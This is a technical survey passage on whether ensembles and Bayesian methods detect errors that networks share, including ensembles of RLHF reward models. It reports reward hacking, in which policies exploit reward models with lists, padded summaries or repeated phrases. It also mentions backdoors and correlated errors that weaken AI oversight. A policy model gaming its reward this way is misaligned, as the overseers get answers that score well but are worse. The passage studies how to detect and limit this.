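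All these estimates are for whole datasets. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes a different ensemble method that also lists the inputs a network has probably got wrong. The method marks inputs on which the network disagrees with the majority of an ensemble, labels them by that majority's vote, adds them to the ensemble's training data and repeats the process. A mistake that the network shares with most of the ensemble would not appear on the list.

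### When the networks share a shortcut

The clearest evidence about shared mistakes comes from *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 networks and 29 shifted datasets. Each method was scored by the rank correlation between its predictions and true accuracy, which is 1 if it puts the networks in the right order and −1 if it reverses that order. The method based on agreement-on-the-line scored 0.991 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.973 on ObjectNet, the photographs of objects in varied settings.

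The agreement method did much worse when a proxy had matched the label for most of the training data but failed on the test group. It scored 0.473 on Waterbirds, 0.162 on the CelebA face photographs and −0.530 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. In the CelebA training data, blond hair was strongly associated with women, and networks tended to confidently label blond men as not blond. When Yu and colleagues tested groups of images without such a strong proxy, the method scored between 0.68 and 0.92. They concluded that the proxies played a key role in the failures.

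A simple calculation shows how agreement can point the wrong way. Take a test group with two possible labels, in which the proxy always gives the wrong one. Suppose each network independently follows the proxy on a share r of the inputs and answers correctly on the rest. Then

accuracy = 1 − r
agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

Agreement is 82% whether r is 0.1 or 0.9, but accuracy is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. Once accuracy is below 50%, networks that rely more on the proxy agree more often and are wrong more often. This may be why a method that treats agreement as a good sign ranked the networks backwards on the chest X-rays, although Yu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

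If every network always follows the proxy, agreement is 100% on both familiar and shifted data. Plain disagreement then gives an error estimate of zero, and the agreement rates don't reveal any drop in accuracy. The networks would give the same outputs if the proxy were the intended rule, so no calculation on those outputs alone can distinguish the two cases, however large the ensemble is.

The same reasoning applies to a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that someone plants in the training data to cause a chosen behaviour. If all members train on the same data, they may all learn the trigger and agree when it appears. Training members on different data could help if some never see the planted examples.

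Correct labels can expose a mistake that all the networks share, but only if people also label inputs on which the networks agree. If all the networks make the same mistake on 10% of inputs in new conditions, labelling 30 random inputs from those conditions has a 96% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes. Labelling only the inputs on which the networks disagree would never find one.

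## Do ensembles and Bayesian methods help with language models and their reward models?

Ensembles of reward models make it harder for a language model to earn reward for bad answers, but they fail when all the members make the same mistake. A *reward model* is a network trained on human preferences to score the outputs of another model. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and training raises the score of the response they prefer relative to the other. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

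P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If a scores 2 points more than b, the predicted chance that a person prefers a is 88%.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model generates n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm such as PPO changes the weights of the language model, called the policy in this setting, so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

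A reward model may be accurate on ordinary responses but overrate a few strange ones, and both methods tend to find those because they search for high scores. RLHF also creates its own distribution shift, because the policy's responses drift away from the ones people compared. The score can then keep rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation* or reward hacking.

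*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. The prompt asked for a company that gives back to the community. After long training, the policy's response kept repeating phrases like "ensure integrity" and "ensure quality". The reward model scored it 7.1, but a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement scored it −0.9.

The usual safeguard is to penalise the policy's *KL divergence* from the original language model, a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved. The penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones.

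### Penalising disagreement

An ensemble of M reward models gives each response M scores, which have to become one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine them:

mean = (1/M) Σₘ rₘ
lowest score = minₘ rₘ
penalised mean = mean − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose that a good response has a true value of 2 and two exploits have a true value of 0. One exploit fools a single member and the other fools all five. With λ = 0.5, the scores are:

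| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploit that fools one member | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.52 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

Averaging ranks the disputed exploit above the good response, because one very high score outweighs four low ones. Using the lowest score or the penalised mean ranks the good response higher. All three methods select the shared exploit.

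The scores must also be on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a reward model that gives 10 and 12 predicts the same preference as one that gives 0 and 2, although their raw scores would look like strong disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

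When an ensemble uses the lowest of its members' scores, only one member has to score an exploit low to block it, but a policy can try many exploits. Suppose there are 1,000 possible exploits and each of five reward models independently gives high scores to 30% of them. About 300 exploits would work against a single model. All five models give the same exploit a high score with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so about two would work against the ensemble. A thorough search might still find one of them, and more will remain if the models' errors are correlated.

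### Tests with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues took their preference labels from a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of from people. The gold model defined true quality, so they could measure exactly when a policy began to get worse. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million. Each ensemble had five members, which shared their pre-training and preference data and differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

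The best-of-n sampling experiments used values of n up to 12,500. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but using its lowest score or penalised mean did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Using the lowest score or the penalised mean reduced it, but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which noticeably reduced performance.

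The variance among the members' scores supports the idea behind the penalty. With noisy labels, it increased about 2.5 times when PPO maximised their mean score, but only by about 20% when PPO maximised the penalised mean. Four or five members were usually enough, and the gains persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters.

The simulated noise may have favoured ensembles, because randomly flipped labels contain no consistent pattern for every member to learn. But if human raters consistently prefer confident-sounding answers, for example, all five members can learn to reward confidence.

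### Different pre-training, same exploits

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pre-trained the language model T5 from scratch five times, with different seeds, at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. Each ensemble had five members. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* had different pre-training seeds, while those of a *finetune ensemble* came from one pre-trained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

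On ordinary test data, the reward models were about equally accurate. The largest ones predicted people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts with a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. Reward models with the same pre-training as the selecting model tended to overrate these responses too, while those with different pre-training gave them significantly lower scores. Two reward models with different pre-training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

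A larger reward model scored responses selected by best-of-n against the starting model's responses. On the Reddit summaries, the selected response won 85.3% of the time with the average single reward model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. Varying the pre-training more than doubled the gain from ensembling. The gap in how the reward models scored each other's choices persisted as the models got larger.

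Pretrain ensembles also did better in RLHF. The judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single reward models. With pretrain ensembles, this happened only when the members were the smallest size. Unlike in the simulated tests, taking the lowest score was generally worse than averaging, although cautious methods did slightly better with smaller reward models on the Reddit summaries.

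Even so, pretrain ensembles did not stop several exploits:

| Task | What changed during RLHF with a pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | The share of responses written as lists rose to about 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages |
| Factual summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, so people's choices gave little reason to reward lists. The ensemble members probably share a preference for lists because of other things they have in common, such as their network design and the kind of text they saw in pre-training. By contrast, people did prefer slightly longer summaries, and RLHF pushed that weak pattern far beyond anything in the data.

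The list exploit varied in strength across ensemble members. Policies trained on three of the five individual members produced lists in about 50% of their responses, as did the policy trained on the average of all five. Using the lowest member score instead of the average might have reduced this exploit.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because ensemble members often disagree about borderline responses but can make the same mistakes about responses far from the training data, which is where RLHF moves the policy. Simplicity bias may partly explain these shared mistakes.

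### How well disagreement predicts error

Shared pre-training was already a suspected problem after a less successful test. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles from copies of one pre-trained language model with 417 million parameters. Each copy got a new random scoring layer and trained on a different random half of the comparisons.

A program used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label. It drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

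This might have happened because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To check, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a known model's probabilities, which let them calculate the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

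The ensemble's averaged predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. Predictions can be well calibrated and still give poor warnings, because the averaged probability doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they started from the same pre-trained model. The later results with pretrain ensembles support this. But staying close to the pre-trained model also lets a reward model learn from few labels. Gleave and Irving's result doesn't contradict the success of Coste and colleagues' penalties. Those penalties depend on the members disagreeing about the exploits a policy finds, and can work even if disagreement is uninformative about ordinary summaries.

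### Adapters instead of whole models

Training several full copies of a large language model is expensive, even without repeating the pre-training. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights W fixed and trains only a small addition, called an *adapter*:

new weights = W + αBA

Here B and A are thin matrices and α is a constant. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) builds a deep ensemble from separately trained adapters.

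Sharing even more of the network may lose little of an ensemble's benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three scoring heads on one shared reward model with three full reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. Both reduced overoptimisation under PPO to a similar degree, and the shared version needed only one pass through the training data instead of three. However, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ensembles of LoRA adapters matched full ensembles in best-of-n sampling but ensembles of final layers gave only limited improvements. Neither study repeated pre-training, so matching a full finetune ensemble does not provide the larger gain from pretrain ensembles.

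*Laplace-LoRA* is a Bayesian alternative that needs only one trained adapter. It fits a bell curve around the adapter's weights and calculates how much that uncertainty changes each output. A reward model then gives each response a score and a variance Λ, and a cautious score is

r − kΛ

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues applied this to a reward model with 70 million parameters, again with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. In best-of-n sampling, the penalty produced better responses than the same reward model without it. Ensembles also did much better than a single reward model, and adding Laplace-LoRA to every member improved them further. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method improves on ensembles and that it also helps in RLHF.

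That comparison may be slightly unfair to ensembles. The ensemble they describe takes a plain mean, with no penalty for disagreement, although Coste and colleagues had found that a penalty helps when labels are noisy. Their combined method doesn't penalise disagreement between members either. It uses

variance of the mean = (1/M²) Σₘ Λₘ

which counts only the uncertainty inside each member. If two members score a response 8 and 1, each with Λ = 0.2, this variance is 0.1, but the variance between their scores is 12.25. A penalty that included both might do better than either method alone.

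### Bayesian adapters on larger models

*Variational* methods learn a distribution over the adapter's weights during training instead of fitting one afterwards. Evidence is mixed on whether they beat ensembles. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for language models that also process images, two variational methods, BLoB and ScalaBL, and a related method, TFB, often did better than deep ensembles and took less time to train. Laplace-LoRA was inconsistent across datasets and used a lot of memory.

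However, *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced ScalaBL, found that deep ensembles were often the best method on all three performance measures for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. ScalaBL's advantage was that it added few parameters. BLoB added 2,560 times as many for similar performance, and Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor. The test data resembled the training data, so these results don't show which method works best under distribution shift. Even a single adapter was much better calibrated on this model than on smaller ones, which leaves less for ensembles or Bayesian methods to improve.

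*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tested accuracy under distribution shift after training on elementary science questions. The table compares its method with a single adapter and a *checkpoint ensemble*, which averages versions of one adapter saved at different points in training.

| Test questions | Single adapter | Checkpoint ensemble | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as in training | 77.7% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
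| Other science, harder | 67.9% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Other science, easier | 77.7% | 77.4% | 78.9% |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 41.1% | 46.3% |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 38.7% | 37.5% |
| Law | 37.4% | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| Health | 48.3% | 48.2% | 50.6% |

Bayesian-LoRA was more accurate on most unfamiliar subjects but worse on engineering. Checkpoints from one training run are usually more alike than separately trained adapters, so a checkpoint ensemble is a weak baseline. The results support sampling over a single adapter, but they don't show that sampling beats a deep ensemble.

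Ensembles and Bayesian methods can also be combined. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) trained five low-rank Bayesian networks to classify the sentiment of film reviews and drew 20 samples from each. Together, the five networks were better calibrated than a single one and better at separating familiar from OOD inputs. They were roughly competitive with a deep ensemble. This result is from a single run, but it fits the concern that a Bayesian approximation around one solution misses other solutions.

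*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* recommends collecting some held-out data and using temperature scaling if calibrated probabilities are the only goal. It found Bayesian adapters most useful when the base model knew little about a subject and there were few training examples. They were also more uncertain than single adapters on OOD inputs and showed promise for choosing which examples to label.

Bayesian adapters, like finetune ensembles, leave out uncertainty about what the model learned in pre-training. They represent uncertainty about the adapter given one fixed pre-trained model, so even exact samples of the adapter would not include it. Eisenstein and colleagues make this point about calculated uncertainty sets in general, which account for the limited number of preference comparisons but not for uncertainty from pre-training.

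### Bayesian inference on a small probe

Bayesian inference becomes practical when only the weights of a small final layer are treated as uncertain. A *probe* is a small classifier or scoring layer that takes a fixed model's internal features as input. For a linear probe, the score is θ·z, where z is the list of features for a response and θ is the probe's weights. With a bell-curve prior, the posterior over θ has a single peak, so the Laplace approximation can be close to exact. One side in the 2024 dispute over Bengio's proposal expected such probes to give most of the benefit of Bayesian inference over a whole network.

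*RewardUQ* (2026) includes this method in a comparison of reward models. The uncertainty of a score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

H = λI + Σ d dᵀ

where d is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses in each training comparison, and λ sets the strength of the prior. The formula for H is a shortcut that counts every comparison equally. The full Laplace formula gives each a weight of at most a quarter, and less when the predicted preference is clear.

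Suppose z has only two features, "helpful" and "written as a list", and in all 99 training comparisons the preferred response is higher by 1 on both. With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of H are 100 and the off-diagonal entries are 99. A response with both features has an uncertainty of 0.10. A list that isn't helpful has an uncertainty of 0.71, because the training data never showed which of the two features people liked. The probe's uncertainty is therefore higher where the intended rule and the proxy disagree.

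An ordinary ensemble of linear probes could miss this. If training pulls all their weights towards zero, there is only one best solution, and every member will reach it whatever its starting weights. The members would then agree about the unhelpful list. *RewardUQ* avoids this collapse in its ensembles by pulling each member towards its own random starting weights. In a linear probe, the weights would keep their starting values wherever the data don't constrain them. If those values were drawn from the prior, the members' disagreement there would match that of samples from the posterior.

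This works only if the fixed model represents the two features separately. If helpful and unhelpful lists have the same internal features, every probe gives them the same score and uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspected a similar problem in CoinRun, where the agent's internal features seemed not to represent the coin.

*RewardUQ* compared the Bayesian probe with ensembles of small scoring heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters and Monte Carlo dropout. The base models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, although the adapter and dropout methods went only up to 4 billion because of their cost. Each method produced a range of plausible scores for every response, and a preference counted as confident if the two responses' ranges did not overlap. The main measure was

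CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong preferences, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. Suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident about 40 of those and 2 of its mistakes. Its result is 0.42. If it were confident about everything, the result would be 0.40, so this measure can give similar marks to reward models with very different warning signals.

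The Bayesian probe did best in most settings, but ensembles of scoring heads beat it when both were trained on one of the three preference datasets. Calibration was similar for all four methods, with errors below 0.1. The choice of base model often mattered more than the method. Probes and heads improved a lot when the base model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. On general-purpose base models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change more of the network. *RewardUQ* did not train policies against these reward models, so a good result there doesn't guarantee protection against reward hacking.

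### Would models from different developers disagree more?

Combining models from several developers avoids repeated pre-training and varies the data and network design as well as the seed. A result from Eisenstein and colleagues suggests this could help. They also judged their policies with PaLM 2, a separately built language model that was not trained on their preference data. This revealed more reward hacking in RLHF than judging with the larger T5 reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble.

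But separately built language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This is more informative than their overall agreement, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. With four options per question and random wrong answers, two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time.

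Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so mixing developers should add some diversity. They were also substantially more correlated between accurate models, so an ensemble of the best available models may combine those whose mistakes are most alike.

Suppose that two models are both wrong on the same 5% of questions. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, checking for disagreement will miss a shared mistake on 3% of all questions. If they chose wrong answers at random, it would miss 1.7%. Some of the correlation may arise because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others and a better model is more likely to choose it, but a reviewer who relies on disagreement would still miss the mistake.

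*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines the same problem when one AI system judges another. Its similarity measure also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities the models give each answer, so it can detect similarities that a count of matching wrong answers would miss. The equivalent test for reward models would be to train a policy against an ensemble of reward models from several developers and check whether it still learns to write everything as a list.

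## Is training a network the same as drawing it from the posterior?

In some linear models, training from a random start is exactly the same as drawing from the posterior. In neural networks it is at best an approximation, and researchers disagree about how close it is. If it were close enough, an ordinary ensemble of five networks could be treated as five posterior samples, and slower sampling methods would be unnecessary.

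### A linear model in which the two are the same

Take a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The only training example has input (1, 0) and a noiseless label of 2.

Every setting that fits this example has w₁ = 2, but w₂ can take any value because the input multiplies it by zero. In the posterior, w₁ is therefore exactly 2 and w₂ still follows the prior.

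Now draw both weights from the prior and train the model by gradient descent on the squared error, (w₁ − 2)². The gradient is

(2(w₁ − 2), 0)

so training moves w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at its random starting value. The trained model is an exact sample from the posterior. At the input (1, 3) it predicts 2 + 3w₂, so the members of an ensemble spread around 2 with a standard deviation of 3. At the training input they all predict 2.

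Matthews and colleagues called this procedure "sample-then-optimise". It works for other linear models with the same kind of prior, because gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that change the predictions on the training data. Both the trained weights and the posterior keep the randomness of the prior in all other directions.

Under two common training practices, trained networks no longer match draws from the posterior. If the weights start near zero, w₂ stays near zero, so every member predicts about 2 at the input (1, 3) and the disagreement vanishes. *Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, has the same effect because it shrinks w₂ towards zero whatever its starting value.

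Weight decay is the usual way to include a prior in training. As McAfee and Barnes explain, adding the penalty turns the training loss into minus the logarithm of the posterior density (up to a constant). Minimising that loss finds a peak of the posterior. The linear model's posterior has only one peak, at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, so every ensemble member ends up there. The peak is the most probable single setting of the weights, but identical copies of it don't represent the uncertainty about w₂.

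Noisy labels need a small change to the procedure. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe a method from Osband and colleagues that adds fresh noise to each member's labels and pulls its weights towards a random starting point instead of zero. Suppose a model has one weight w with the same prior, and the only label is 2 with a noise variance of 1. The posterior then has mean 1 and variance ½. Each member draws a starting weight w₀ and a noisy label y′, then minimises

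(y′ − w)² + (w − w₀)²

The solution is w = (y′ + w₀)/2. Across ensemble members, w has mean (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = ½, both the same as the posterior's. The ensembles of scoring heads in *RewardUQ* relied on a similar pull towards random starting weights.

### Why very wide networks miss the posterior

The output of a very wide neural network is nearly linear in its weights. The wider the hidden layers, the less each weight has to move to fit the data, and over such small movements the output changes almost in proportion to the change in the weights. He et al. explain why this near-linearity is not enough to make an ensemble of very wide networks sample the posterior, at least when the networks are trained on squared error.

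Suppose the network has one training input x with label y, and let f₀ be the function it computes before training. After training, its prediction at another input z is

f(z) = f₀(z) + g × (y − f₀(x))

where g is the share of the correction at x that carries over to z. In the linear model above, g is exactly the share that Bayes' rule would use, because the same weights produce both the random starting function and the correction. In a wide network, the correction involves the weights of every layer, but the starting function has only the amount of variation that corresponds to the final layer.

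As an example with invented numbers, suppose the label is 2 and the starting outputs at x and z each have variance 1, with covariance 0.5. Including the variation due to the hidden layers would raise the variances to 2 and the covariance to 0.6. Training all layers makes g the ratio of this covariance to this variance, 0.6/2 = 0.3, so the trained predictions at z have variance 1 − 2(0.3)(0.5) + 0.3² = 0.79.

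| | Mean prediction at z | Variance at z |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Posterior, if the prior has only the final layer's variation | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Posterior, if the prior has every layer's variation | 0.6 | 1.82 |

The ordinary ensemble matches neither posterior. It has the same mean as the bottom row but less than half the variance, so its members agree too much.

He and colleagues correct this by adding a random function to each member's output. Training leaves this function fixed but adjusts the rest of the network to cancel it at the training examples. Away from those examples, the function supplies the missing variation. In the limit of infinite width, each corrected member is an exact sample from the posterior in the bottom row. The correction needs very little extra computing, and He and colleagues prove that in this limit a corrected ensemble is never more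 confident than an ordinary one. Training only the final layer would also give exact samples, from the posterior in the middle row, but the hidden layers would then stay random and learn nothing.

They tested the correction on finite networks. After training on the first 700,000 records of a 2008 flight-delay dataset, the corrected ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on flights soon afterwards and better on flights later in the year. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on both digits and letters, counting every answer about a letter as wrong. Among predictions made with about 60% confidence or more, the corrected ensembles had an error rate over 15% lower, because they were less confident about the letters. Their error on digits was about 0.2% higher. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and added photographs of house numbers to the test, there was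 no clear difference in how well confidence predicted error.

When applied to misgeneralisation, the theory has the same limitation as Dern and colleagues' work on random feature models. It describes networks whose weights barely change during training, so it doesn't cover ensembles whose members have learned different features.

### How often training finds each function

Even if an ensemble's weights are not posterior samples, its members might compute each function about as often as networks drawn from the posterior would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using small batches of data.

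They compared two probabilities for each function, where a function is a list of answers to 50 or 100 test questions with two possible labels each. The first is the probability that SGD, from a random start, ends at that function once the network fits all the training data. The second is the function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function, given that the network fits the training data. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 10³⁰.

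| Network | Task | Training and test examples | Match between the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers of 1,024 units | Odd or even handwritten digits | 10,000 and 100 | Typically within a factor of ten |
| Convolutional, with 32 filters and a layer of 1,024 units | Two groups of clothing | 10,000 and 100 | Strong correlation |
| LSTM, a design for sequences, with 256 outputs | Positive or negative film reviews | 45,000 and 50 | Reasonable correlation |
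| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 256 units | Measurements of the ionosphere | 301 and 50 | Fairly good correlation |

For the digits, Mingard and colleagues trained the network with SGD a million times and drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior. The SGD runs and the posterior samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. A few dozen functions made up 90% of the runs, and the same was true of the samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior samples.

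Drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so these posterior samples came from a *Gaussian process*, which describes the functions computed by infinitely wide networks with random weights. For networks trained on squared error, the researchers could sample from its posterior directly. For the usual classification loss, they needed a second approximation, which may be why the match was looser with that loss.

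The result is striking given how many functions were possible, but it is weaker evidence about proxy rules. The test images resembled the training images, so the functions differed mainly in which few images they got wrong. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent. If SGD and the posterior each misclassify one image 20% of the time and another 10% of the time, each will misclassify both images about 2% of the time, so their probabilities for whole functions will match too. A network that has learned a proxy makes many related errors at once, and this test hardly covered that case. A factor of ten could also matter a lot for a small ensemble, since a rule with a posterior probability of 10% might appear in only one training run in a hundred.

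The experiments also cast doubt on applying the theory of very wide networks to ordinary ones. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples from the theory's description of training, which assumes infinite width and infinitely small steps. The functions in those samples accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs. In this test, SGD on a real network was closer to the posterior than the theory suggests, possibly because real training takes larger steps.

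### Why simple functions take up more of weight space

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions comes mainly from the network's design and is already present before training. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) had earlier explained why a large region of weight space has an advantage. A posterior sample falls around a given minimum of the loss with probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which depends on both how well the minimum fits the data and how much prior probability surrounds it. A sample can therefore be more likely to fall around a broad minimum than around a slightly deeper but narrower one.

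*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, explains how the size of such a region depends on the function. Suppose there are two weights, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², it is below a small value ε only when both weights are close to zero, in a region of area πε. If the loss is w₁², the second weight can take any value, and the area is 4√ε. For ε = 0.0001, the first area is about 0.0003 and the second is 0.04, more than 100 times as large.

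In general, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the *learning coefficient*. It is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. Functions that need fewer precisely set weights tend to have lower coefficients. With n training examples, the posterior probability of a region is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ)

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. If two rules fit equally well but their coefficients differ by ½, then 10,000 examples favour the simpler one by a factor of about 100, leaving aside constants that depend on the prior.

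This refines the earlier CoinRun calculation, which treated each rule as a fixed set of weights. Under that assumption, training on levels with the coin on the right did not change the odds between "head right" and "get the coin". In a real network, many weight settings implement a rule only approximately, and each new example makes some of them less probable. The simpler rule loses less of its volume, so more levels of the same kind could push the posterior further towards "head right", even though both rules fit all of them.

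"Simple" here means simple for a particular network design. Copying a binary number is a very short rule, but a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers will not reliably copy even numbers.

Singular learning theory describes the posterior when there are many training examples, not the path that gradient descent takes. A larger region should be easier to reach from a random start, but training could still end in a smaller region that it reaches sooner. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes a closer link for SGD with a constant step size, which first approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the points it visits while bouncing approximate samples from the posterior near that optimum, but this doesn't establish how often training should reach each of the other optima.

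If training and the posterior share a preference for simple functions, replacing one with the other will not remove simplicity bias.

### Can an ensemble approximate the average without sampling?

Wilson and Izmailov argue that an ensemble can approximate the Bayesian model average even if it contains no true posterior samples, because in practice we can evaluate only a few points in weight space. Ten random draws could include near-duplicates or networks from improbable regions. Points that are typical of the posterior and give different predictions would be a better choice, and separate training runs tend to find such points.

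They illustrate this with a small regression problem, using 5,000 HMC samples as the reference. Increasing the ensemble to as many as 50 members brought its predictions much closer to those from HMC. Adding samples from a variational approximation helped very little, because they all came from around one peak of the posterior and made similar predictions. Similar comparisons exist for larger networks, although researchers disagree about whether HMC covers the posterior properly in those cases.

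The argument depends on how the networks are weighted. Suppose one group of networks has 90% of the posterior probability and assigns a probability of 0.9 to going right, while another group has 10% and assigns 0.1. The exact average is 0.82. An ensemble with one network from each group includes both rules, but its equally weighted average is 0.5. To get 0.82, either someone must estimate the groups' posterior probabilities or training must reach the two groups in a ratio of nine to one.

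Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, show why ordinary training has no reason to produce that ratio. They treat an ensemble as a distribution Q over weights and consider the objective

average loss under Q + λ × D(Q, P)

where P is the prior, D measures how far Q is from it, and λ here sets the strength of that penalty. Without the penalty, if two settings have the same lowest loss, any mixture of them is equally good. The random starts then decide how many members end up at each. With the penalty, the best mixture is unique. If the loss is minus the log likelihood, D is the KL divergence and λ is 1, that mixture is the posterior.

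D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, also argue that ordinary ensembles need not approach the posterior, however many members they have. If the posterior for a single weight is a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, training to the peak puts every member at 0, so a thousand members have no more spread than one. Adding random noise of the right size to each training step would keep the members spread out, but ordinary ensembles don't do this.

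These results mean that the proportions in an ordinary ensemble are not reliable estimates of posterior probabilities. They don't refute Wilson and Izmailov, who accept that ensembles are approximate. An ensemble can still be the best use of ten networks even if the approximation never becomes exact.

Much of the remaining dispute is about which assumptions count as Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) gives assumptions under which an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) connects ensembles with *empirical Bayes*, which uses the data to help set the prior. Such a prior may be useful, but it no longer represents what someone believed before seeing the data.

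### Ensembles that converge, and why they seldom predict better

D'Angelo and Fortuin make the members of an ensemble repel one another. At each step, member i moves by an amount proportional to

∇log p(wᵢ|D) − ∇log ρ(wᵢ)

where ρ is the density of the members around wᵢ, which the method estimates from their positions. The first term pulls the member towards a peak of the posterior, and the second pushes it away from crowded areas.

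In the bell-curve example, the pull on a member at w is −w. If the members have a standard deviation of 0.5, the push is 4w, so they move apart. When their standard deviation reaches 1, the push has fallen to w and cancels the pull. The members then stop moving, and their distribution matches the posterior. The proof requires infinitely many members because the estimate of ρ is exact only in that case.

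Pushing weights apart doesn't always produce different behaviour, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried pushing the members' outputs apart. On a small regression problem, this came closer to HMC than an ordinary ensemble did, especially in the gap between two clusters of data. However, their method compares outputs on batches of training inputs, where a network that heads right and one that seeks the coin give the same outputs. The repulsion therefore can't directly separate them.

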